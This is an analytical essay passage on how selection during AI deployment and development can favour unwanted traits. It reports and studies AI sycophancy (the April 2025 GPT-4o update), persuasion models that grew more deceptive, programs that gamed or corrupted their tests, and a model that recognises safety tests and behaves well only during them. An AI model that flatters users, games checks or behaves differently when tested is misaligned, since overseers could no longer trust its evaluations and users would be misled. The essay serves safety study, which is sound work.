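Selection continues after a laboratory releases a model. Users stay with some assistants and abandon others, companies keep the versions that retain users, and text from popular models ends up in the training data of later ones. A count that stops at release, like the earlier 15-bit example, leaves all of this out. Companies log much of the activity, but the selection favours many traits that nobody set out to choose.

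### Three conditions for evolution

Evolution by selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success, much the same conditions Arthur applied to gradient training. *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, calls them Lewontin's conditions, after the biologist Richard Lewontin, and argues that AI development as a whole probably meets all three.

AI products vary because companies offer competing models and change them often. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 Instant model to write more naturally, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers.

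Successors inherit traits partly because developers start from versions that worked and copy rivals' popular features. Models also inherit through data, since later training sets contain text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes the ideal case as

P(t+1) = Q(t)

where Q(t) is how often each next word follows a given context in the training data, and P(t+1) is what the retrained model predicts. The new model simply reproduces the mix it learned from. The paper finds that a fairly small amount of real data keeps repeated retraining stable, even when most of the text comes from models.

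But a stable process can settle in a bad place if people choose which outputs to spread. Suppose 10% of human answers are flattering, and people share a flattering model answer twice as often as a plain one. If a is the share of human text in each training set and p is the current share of flattering answers, the next share is

0.1a + (1 − a) × 2p/(1 + p)

Flattery settles at 25% of answers when half of the data comes from humans, and at 82% when a tenth does. If people shared flattering and non-flattering answers at the same rate, it would return to 10% in either case.

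Versions also differ in how long they last. OpenAI announced on the day of the GPT-5.5 Instant update that it would retire two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5. Users sometimes influence such decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that devoted users of GPT-4o, an older and notably agreeable model, once saved it from retirement. By early 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and OpenAI set 13 February as its last day. AI products therefore meet the three conditions, although a company may also drop a model for reasons unrelated to users' preferences, such as cost.

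### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, shows how a deployment loop can go wrong even when people run it and keep records. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

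OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. Its engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the result. This GPT‑4o update combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

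Before release, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, and in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave it to a small group of users and compared the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

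OpenAI therefore had to choose between good scores and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was behaving badly and changed its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

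OpenAI was able to stop the loop, and did so quickly by the standards of most industries. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a fault could reach a great many people within days. Human judgement had failed earlier. The testers knew something the scores didn't show, but their doubts were not enough to block the launch.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings in training, and it lists the same ratings among the results its A/B tests measure. This is the same problem as testing the door-seeking agent only on red doors, because a model trained to earn approval tends to do well on a test of approval whether or not its answers have improved.

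Outer selection probably did little to create the sycophancy. The launch decision supplied at most one bit of information, while reinforcement learning shaped the model's answers. The case is better evidence that outer selection can miss a fault when it shares a criterion with training. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

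### Products that change their users

An A/B test treats users as fixed, but a product can change what its users want and which people remain users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning program exploits such changes. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, which is all its designers want, or by making its audience more predictable.

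In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a simple learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. This stood for giving up reward now to make the future environment more rewarding. The learner was trained only on its score in the current round, so it was supposed to defect. Under ordinary training, it almost never cooperated.

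They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which works much like the one for the Quake agents. At intervals, it ranked learners by their latest rewards, replaced the bottom 20% with copies from the top 20%, and randomly altered the learning rates. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated, although nobody had changed the reward or told them to consider later rounds. Learners that happened to cooperate were more likely to be receiving the benefit of earlier cooperation when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them.

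Krueger and colleagues found a remedy that worked in this simple setting. They kept moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefited from its sacrifice. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and very frequent selection. The outer loop wasn't the only cause of the problem, because Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, kept cooperating in three of five runs without one.

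The researchers also built a simulated news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in the users' interests and the mix of users. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those trained with the outer loop changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Moving learners between environments did not work well here. Since the researchers built these effects into the simulation, the experiment shows that an outer loop can strengthen them, but not how large they are in real products.

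Departing users can also distort later A/B tests. Imagine a service with 1,000 users, of whom half like flattery and half dislike it. It releases a flattering assistant, and each month a tenth of the remaining users who dislike flattery leave. After a year, 78% of the remaining users like flattery. A properly randomised A/B test would now find a large majority for the flattering version, whereas the original users were evenly split. The test would correctly measure what current users prefer, but who those users are depends partly on the earlier release.

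### Feedback while a model is running

Feedback can change a system's behaviour without changing any weights. Suppose an agent runs a charity's social media account. Each day it posts four messages, notes which one got the most reactions and bases the next day's messages on it. Readers supply up to 2 bits of selection a day, or up to 60 bits in a month. A register of model versions would show the same model throughout, because the selected traits accumulate in the agent's notes.

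This loop works only if the model can learn from its notes, and models sometimes learn the wrong thing from them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language-model agents that saw a record of a failed tool call together with its error message. All six models became more likely to make the same call again. When the models chose the most likely text at each step, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, up from 0% before they had seen it. Most of the effect came from the call appearing in the transcript, regardless of what the error message said. A log of failures may therefore make such models more likely to repeat them.

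Tests before release can easily miss effects that need time and real users to develop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence what they predict, notes that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for a while. An overseer of the charity's agent would need to save its notes at intervals and test the agent with each set, because retesting the underlying model would show no change.

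### Models that compete for an audience

Engagement and sales can reward a model for misleading people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with 8 billion weights to sell products, win votes and attract readers. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In the simpler of two training methods, the model then learned to imitate the majority's choice. Each majority choice supplied at most one bit, so a training run with this method received at most 1,024 bits from its audience. The second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

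The models had explicit instructions to be truthful. El and Zou had another model check their messages for problems such as misrepresentation, disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. These problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. With the second method, the Qwen model won 57.5% of its social media contests against its untrained self, and its rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

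The link between winning and misleading varied. In the sales task, the simpler method raised Qwen's win rate by only 0.08 points, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The other model, Llama, attracted more readers on social media after training, while its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the second method. Competition can therefore increase dishonesty even when dishonesty isn't needed to succeed.

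Simulated audiences are also imperfect substitutes for real ones. El and Zou did check one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Their experiment, like many real products, combines outer selection by an audience with gradient training on the winners, so it can't show how much harm selection alone would cause.

### Does competition favour selfish AI?

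A broader argument holds that such pressures will eventually produce AI systems that spread at people's expense. "Selfish" here describes a system's effects and implies no intention, much as a parasite harms its host without meaning to. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems vary, pass on traits and succeed to different degrees, so traits that help a system spread become more common.
2. Competition between companies and between states will largely decide which systems spread, because developers who pay for caution lose ground to those who don't.
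3. A system with fewer scruples has more options. It can do whatever an honest rival does, and can also deceive people or break rules when that pays.
4. The conditions that make altruism pay in nature will be weak between AI systems and people. *Evolutionary Pressures* points out that animals can benefit from helping relatives, who share their genes, and argues that nothing similar restrains selection among pieces of information.

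The examples above support the first premise well, but it doesn't establish which traits will spread. The main objection is to the second premise. People decide which models to train and run, so AI development may resemble dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Breeders have made dogs far tamer than wolves, and a company can likewise discard a model that deceives its customers, even if the model is useful.

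That comparison is reassuring only for traits that the breeder notices and dislikes. In the GPT-4o case, ChatGPT's users were the breeders, and they seemed to like the sycophantic model in the A/B test. Competition may also make breeders keep a trait they dislike. If a slightly deceptive sales agent brings in more money, a company that refuses to use one might lose its market to a competitor that does.

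Regulation can change which systems succeed, and so weaken the third premise. Suppose an agent that breaks a rule earns $2 more per task than an honest one, and the fine is $50 for each violation detected. Breaking the rule becomes unprofitable once regulators detect more than 4% of violations. If they detect only 1%, the dishonest agent still earns $1.50 more per task on average, and the fine favours agents that are hard to catch. A law therefore needs enough inspection to deter violations, and companies it can't be enforced against may still benefit from breaking it.

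The fourth premise omits that today's AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and customers, so for now being useful is one of the best ways for a model to spread. The argument is stronger as a forecast about systems that could obtain resources without human approval. It also depends on competition staying intense, and governments could agree to limit that competition.

### AI lineages that design their successors

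Human control becomes less direct if AI systems design their own successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case, starting from an equation that evolutionary biologists use to separate selection from changes between generations. If z is a trait and f is fitness, meaning how much a variant reproduces,

change in average z = Cov(f/average f, z) + average change from parent to successor

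The first term is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which is positive when variants with more of the trait reproduce more. The second term, which is weighted by reproductive success, covers any change in the trait between parent and successor, including changes made by deliberate design.

Suppose two assistants have equal market shares and score 2 and 6 for flattery, an average of 4. If their shares shift to 40% and 60%, the average rises to 4.4 even though neither assistant has changed. If engineers then make each successor 0.5 points less flattering, the average falls to 3.9. So design can outweigh selection, but only if engineers measure the trait and keep correcting it.

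In Harris's model, possible AI programs form an endlessly branching tree. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each possible successor, and people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive. A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. A line whose fitness alternates between 4 and 0.25 is no bigger after ten generations, because each loss cancels the gain before it. A line with a steady fitness of 1.5 grows about 58-fold over the same period, even though its fitness never reaches 4.

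Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a program might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. Harris proves that average fitness does rise towards the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that makes only further copies of itself. Good programs then stay in the population while others produce new designs.

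But the fittest programs may not be the most useful. Suppose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving human evaluators. A program that is very able and very deceptive is then fitter than one that is only very able. Harris shows that if the two parts vary and evolve independently, then under the same conditions evolution drives both to their highest reachable levels.

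This result is conditional and gives no date or speed. It doesn't predict deception where deception earns no extra resources. It also depends heavily on the assumption that ability and deception are independent. If effort spent on deceiving evaluators reduced ability, or if evaluators punished deception heavily enough, the fittest program might be honest. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AIs, programs that adapt their designs to what people do, and borrowing of code between lineages, although real developers constantly borrow from one another.

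Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tasks, as the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Automatic scoring would also exclude people like OpenAI's expert testers, who noticed something the scores had not shown.

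### An estimate for one deployment loop

Meta has published enough about one of its products to allow a rough estimate in bits. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven were internal and the next eight were public. For each version, the team collected conversations, trained reward models to predict which replies people would find engaging, trained several candidate models and picked one. It then compared the new model with a baseline in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement.

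The following estimate rests on invented figures for the number of candidates and the fate of failed versions.

| Choice | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a model for each of 15 versions | The team compares 8 distinct candidates and keeps the best | 45 |
| A/B tests of 8 public versions | 7 in 8 new versions would pass, and Meta withdraws any that fail | 1.5 |
| Total | Each version builds on the one before | 46.5 |

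The A/B tests contribute little because nearly every version passes, so each test adds only 0.19 bits of selection. The number of candidates per version matters much more. The total would be 31.5 bits with 4 candidates and 61.5 bits with 16. As in the earlier ledger, these figures are upper limits for candidates designed in advance.

The table also omits selection during training. For each version, the team had a model write several replies to real users' messages and trained on replies that the reward models favoured. If the team chose one of eight replies to each of 10,000 messages, those choices would supply up to 30,000 bits. These bits reach the model through gradient training, so they don't belong in the same total. But users influence them, because Meta also chose training replies using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

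Users also choose which characters to talk to, and so which conversations can become training data. Meta limited each character to 3% of the conversations it selected. This stops one character from dominating the data, but thousands of popular characters could still share a trait that affects the next model.

An alternative is to estimate bits from the result, as Yudkowsky's measure does, by asking how unusual the chosen model is. The largest gain in engagement depth, one of Meta's two main measures, was 19.4%. To turn this into bits, one has to know how much engagement would have varied among versions built without selection. If those versions had followed a bell curve centred on the baseline, the answer would depend on its standard deviation:

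| Assumed standard deviation of engagement | Bits for a 19.4% gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 2% | 72 |

Nobody knows which row is right, because the reference distribution consists of models that Meta didn't build. The phrase "without selection" is also ambiguous. It could mean choosing at random among the candidates the team trained, which would treat the effects of user data on training as part of the background. It could also mean training with no user data at all, which would count those effects as selection and give a much larger figure.

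Across these versions, the rate at which the model violated its instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which clearly benefits people who design characters. It is harder to judge whether longer conversations are good, since people may keep talking because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop.

Meta could measure part of the reference distribution by training several versions without engagement data and giving them to random groups of users at the same time. This would cost money, and some users would get a worse product. The groups would contain only people who had stayed with earlier versions, so the experiment could not measure the preferences of those who had left.

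## Can selection without foresight still produce behaviour that escapes its overseers?

Selection can produce behaviour that evades its overseers without any foresight. If candidates differ in how they look to an overseer, pass those differences on, and are removed when they look bad, the survivors will look good however they behave when unobserved. Researchers who breed computer programs and farmers who weed rice fields have both seen this happen.

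### Programs that stopped replicating during a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised them. In one, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication from speeding up. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

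Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The filter let these organisms through because they seemed not to replicate at all, but they replicated quickly once they were back in the main population.

The filter deleted mutants that replicated fast everywhere and spared any fast mutant whose code happened to halt on the test inputs, so no organism had to understand that it was in a test. Such a mutant might be extremely rare, but the Np bound on rare traits is little reassurance when a population keeps producing mutants and a single success can multiply.

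Ofria then gave the test random inputs like those in the main environment, so that organisms could not use the inputs to detect a test. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and its offspring then benefited from the speed-up. Repeating the test ten times would have caught all but 1 in 1,024 of these mutants, but a mutant that performed the tasks one time in ten would still have passed all ten runs 35% of the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

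Ofria had far better access than most overseers, since he could rerun any organism under any conditions. Even so, a complete log of his tests would have shown only mutants that his rule allowed. Organisms that seemed not to replicate in the test were leaving many descendants in the main population, which the rule ignored. To notice the problem, someone had to compare the test results with what was happening in that population.

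In another case, a candidate corrupted the test used to score it. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored candidates by how closely their output matched correct answers kept in files. One candidate deleted those files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and many others. The scores looked like a breakthrough, and the researchers learned otherwise only by inspecting the programs, which were still broken. In another project, which limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

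Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 that researchers sent in after a call for anecdotes, so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often. The researchers usually found the loophole and closed it, partly because a program that sleeps forever is obviously useless to anyone who looks at it. Not every fault is so easy to recognise.

### Weeds that look like rice

Barnyard grass is a weed that usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but in many Asian rice paddies it grows upright with green stems, like rice. In the 1930s, the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds can evolve to mimic crops, which biologists now call Vavilovian mimicry. WashU's *Hiding in plain sight*, an account of research on the weed's genome, gives the likely cause. Farmers weeding by hand pulled up whatever stood out, so over hundreds of generations the plants that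 blended in left more seed.

Researchers sequenced 328 samples of barnyard grass from the Yangtze River basin. According to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), the rice mimics had less genetic diversity than the ordinary form and showed signs of selection in parts of their genome. The two forms separated about 1,000 years ago, during the Song Dynasty, when the region's population was growing fast and rice was becoming the staple grain. WashU adds that a quick-maturing rice introduced at the time allowed two harvests a year, which may have led farmers to weed more intensively. That link is plausible, but the evidence for it is the timing.

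The farmers could see a plant's stems and shape but not its ancestry, and the two species are especially hard to tell apart as seedlings. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* describes how much work it took to classify the weeds properly. The researchers grew more than 800 samples in an experimental paddy, each three times, and repeated the experiment the next year with about 250.

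Better records would not have helped the farmers much, because even a perfect tally of the weeds they pulled would have included only plants they recognised as weeds. A falling tally could have meant that the fields had fewer weeds or that the weeds were getting harder to spot.

Selection this weak can be hard to notice while it is happening. Suppose one barnyard grass plant in a million resembles rice, the grass has one generation a year, and the resemblance raises a plant's chance of surviving the weeding by a tenth. Each year then adds only about 0.14 bits of selection, roughly as much as a laboratory applies by releasing nine in ten of its models. Even so, mimics would make up half of the weeds after about 145 years. If the advantage were one hundredth, it would take about 1,400 years.

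The evolutionary biologist R. Ford Denison told The New York Times (2013) that biotechnologists would have no idea how to make one plant look like another, though a thousand years of selection had done it. Blind selection can therefore produce results that nobody could have designed, and such results are hard to anticipate.

Changing the method of control changes what evolves. The rice mimic never became widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, one of the researchers, suspects this is because American farmers rely on machines instead of weeding by hand. Farmers who use herbicides select for herbicide resistance instead of mimicry. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* reports several resistance mutations in barnyard grasses.

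Software that identifies weeds may soon select for weeds that look like crops, as hand weeding did. Guy Coleman raises this possibility in GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*. Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, points out that computers make fewer errors because they don't get tired or bored. Fewer errors would leave fewer surviving weeds. But a program tends to make the same mistake in every field, while a tired farmer's mistakes vary from day to day, so a weed that benefits from the program's mistake has a steadier advantage.

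### A population selected by alignment tests

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to AI models. His simulation represents each model as a collection of "beliefs", each with two numbers. The value, v, is how much good or harm the belief does in the world, and the alignment signal, a, is how good it looks on a test. A belief counts as deceptive if it does harm but looks good (v below 0 and a above 0). "Deceptive" doesn't imply intention here, because a belief in the simulation can't detect a test or respond to one.

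Each question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of the activated beliefs. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation, and a parameter β sets how much more likely. A model that scores 0.2 higher than another is 1.2 times as likely to be chosen when β is 1, and 20 times as likely when β is 15. Offspring are copies of their parents, and in some versions random mutations replace a few of their beliefs.

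The most important parameter is ρ, the correlation between a belief's signal and its value. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1. With ρ at 0, selection raised the average share to 35%. It did so by removing beliefs that looked bad, half of which were harmless. The final test scores were nearly the same for every value of ρ, between 0.39 and 0.43, while the average true value ranged from about zero to 0.40. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told the good outcomes from the bad ones.

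Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had high value and a high signal, neutral beliefs were slightly positive on both, and deceptive beliefs had negative value but the same high signal as benign ones. Deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population when their cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, and 55% when it supplied 50%.

The increase from 10% to 32% overstates the effect of selection, because the 10% is the size of one cluster, while the 32% counts every belief that does harm and looks good, including many from the neutral cluster. If the other two clusters are equal in size, value and signal vary independently within each cluster, and their standard deviations are between 0.5 and 1, then about a quarter of all beliefs would have counted as deceptive before selection began. On those assumptions, selection raised the share by roughly a third.

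Mutation gave selection more variants to act on, and at the highest setting of β it raised average test scores from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with the scores. With mutation, it was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

Eicher also tried several ways of improving the tests:

- Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs didn't significantly change test scores, and it lowered true value by 0.06.
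- Gradually raising the correlation between signal and value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered test scores, and the gain in true value fell just short of statistical significance.
- Doing both, with mutation, cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.12, with no significant change in test scores.

New questions alone did not help, perhaps because they still rewarded the same misleading signal. The simulation also assumes that the correlation improves, but improving it is the hard part in practice. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are needed.

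This is a toy model by a single author. Its beliefs are separate items that add up, every evaluator is alike, and the starting clusters are invented. It shows how harmful traits can spread under a test that is right on average, but its percentages are not evidence about real AI systems.

### When outer selection favours inner search

The weeds and digital organisms did not plan, but selection can also produce candidates that do. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when this pays. Suppose an outer process has P bits of optimisation to spend and candidates have to cope with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. The process can spend all its bits on ready-made responses, which gives P/N bits per situation. It can also spend f(x) bits on finding a candidate that does x bits of searching itself, whatever the situation. Each situation then gets

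(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total.

For example, let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose a search procedure takes 400 bits to find and is worth 10 bits in every situation. With 10 kinds of situation, ready-made responses give 100 bits each, while the searching candidate gets only 70. With 1,000 kinds, ready-made responses give 1 bit each and the searching candidate gets 10.6. The two do equally well at 40 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why search should become more advantageous as environments become more varied.

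Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution as their main example. Plants mostly follow fixed responses that evolution has tuned, while humans search for actions that suit their circumstances, including ones that none of their ancestors met. People also don't generally care how common their genes become, which is what evolution selected for, and some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an "evocative analogy", and as some evidence that an outer optimiser can produce an inner one with different goals.

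Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A program that can solve any maze can be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze, so a process that favours short descriptions might find the general solver even if it only ever used one maze. This may apply to outer loops that choose a genome, a prompt or a network design instead of individual weights. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this "information funnel" adds pressure towards compact solutions such as search. They note that ordinary deep learning has no such funnel because it sets the weights directly, but that selection among network designs might have one.

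For an inner optimiser to appear, the outer process must also be able to reach it through the changes it makes to candidates. Most training methods make small changes, which may not be enough, since a search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place. An outer loop over coding agents can make larger changes because a language model writes each one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents added a selection loop to their own code, which shows that outer selection can produce search inside a candidate.

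Developers could make inner search less likely by keeping tasks narrow, limiting how much computation a model does when it runs, or supplying an explicit search program so the model has less need to learn one. The first two measures would make current models much less useful, since customers want general assistants that can reason at length about new problems.

### The dispute over evolution as evidence

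Some researchers use human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities after which methods for keeping AI aligned stop working. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that evolution offers no evidence for this, because human abilities jumped for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Evolution shaped brains that learned quickly, but most of what each brain learned was lost at death. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, passing on even one ten-thousandth of that learning would have made culture about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

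AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, not into millions of small models that they delete after a single comparison. To reproduce the human case, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Build an inner learning process whose objective makes no reference to human values.
2. Give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process.
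3. Let it run with no supervision or correction.

He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about performance. He also denies that the comparison between ancestral and modern behaviour is an example of a trained system failing in a new setting. Modern people learned afresh in the modern environment, so they are more like a new training run than like ancient people moved to a new environment.

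Pope allows that AI could still improve very quickly, for example by contributing to AI research or gathering its own training data. But he expects such changes to be less abrupt than the one humans went through, and developers could study them in experiments beforehand.

Inner learning can outrun outer selection without a billionfold advantage, as long as it changes the agent faster than the overseer can correct it. If an agent revises its notes every minute and people review the agent once a week, it makes about 10,000 revisions between reviews. Whether anything important accumulates in that time depends on what the agent can learn without help.

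In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes says open-ended progress needs three ingredients: new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to build on them. In his view, Pope discusses only how ideas are generated and passed on, and leaves out selection and accumulation. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even if nobody gave them new data or selected among them, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. An AI with the same ability could move far beyond its training even if the outer loop made no further changes to it.

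Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public models did not yet combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. Since then, systems such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine have added selection and accumulation through programs around the model. AI can now build on its own results, but much of the accumulation happens in archives that people can read.

Byrnes also quotes an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, which doesn't depend on evolution, for why goals might fall behind abilities. An outer loop can correct a system's false belief because the belief makes its predictions fail, but the loop has no error to correct when a wrong goal agrees with the right one in every tested case, as in the mazes where every door is red.

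Pope's case against a close analogy with evolution is strong. Evolution had no overseer to inspect what brains were learning or to intervene. A laboratory can oversee an outer loop in these ways, but the loop's safety then depends on whether it does. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* reaches a similar view through a story by Byrnes, in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. The danger in the story arises because Ev is absent, not because the process uses generations.

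### What a loop without foresight cannot do

Selection without foresight cannot prepare candidates for a test they have never faced. Ofria's organisms had a response to the fixed inputs but none to random ones, so they had to evolve a new evasion. A surprise test can therefore catch evasion that evolved against an earlier one, at least until the overseer starts selecting on the new test. Byrnes adds that evolution works only on problems that allow an enormous amount of trial and error. A laboratory that makes a single comparison of 64 models gives blind selection much less opportunity than a rice field does, but automated loops with thousands of candidates give it more.

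None of this protects an overseer from candidates that have foresight of their own. Suppose that one model in 100 can recognise a safety test and behaves well only while the test lasts, so it always passes. If a tenth of the other 99 models pass, about 11 pass in total, including the evasive one, and a model chosen at random from those has a 9% chance of being evasive. If the laboratory makes the test so strict that only 1 in 100 of the others pass, the chance rises to about 50%. The stricter test makes evasion more common among the models that pass, even though the laboratory never wanted evasive models and the selection process has no foresight.

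Ofria's final fix avoided this problem because it measured organisms in normal operation, where fast replication was the behaviour he wanted to prevent. A program can easily count copies, but nobody can count as reliably how often a deployed model deceives its users. To copy his fix, an overseer would first have to find something in ordinary use that reveals the fault.
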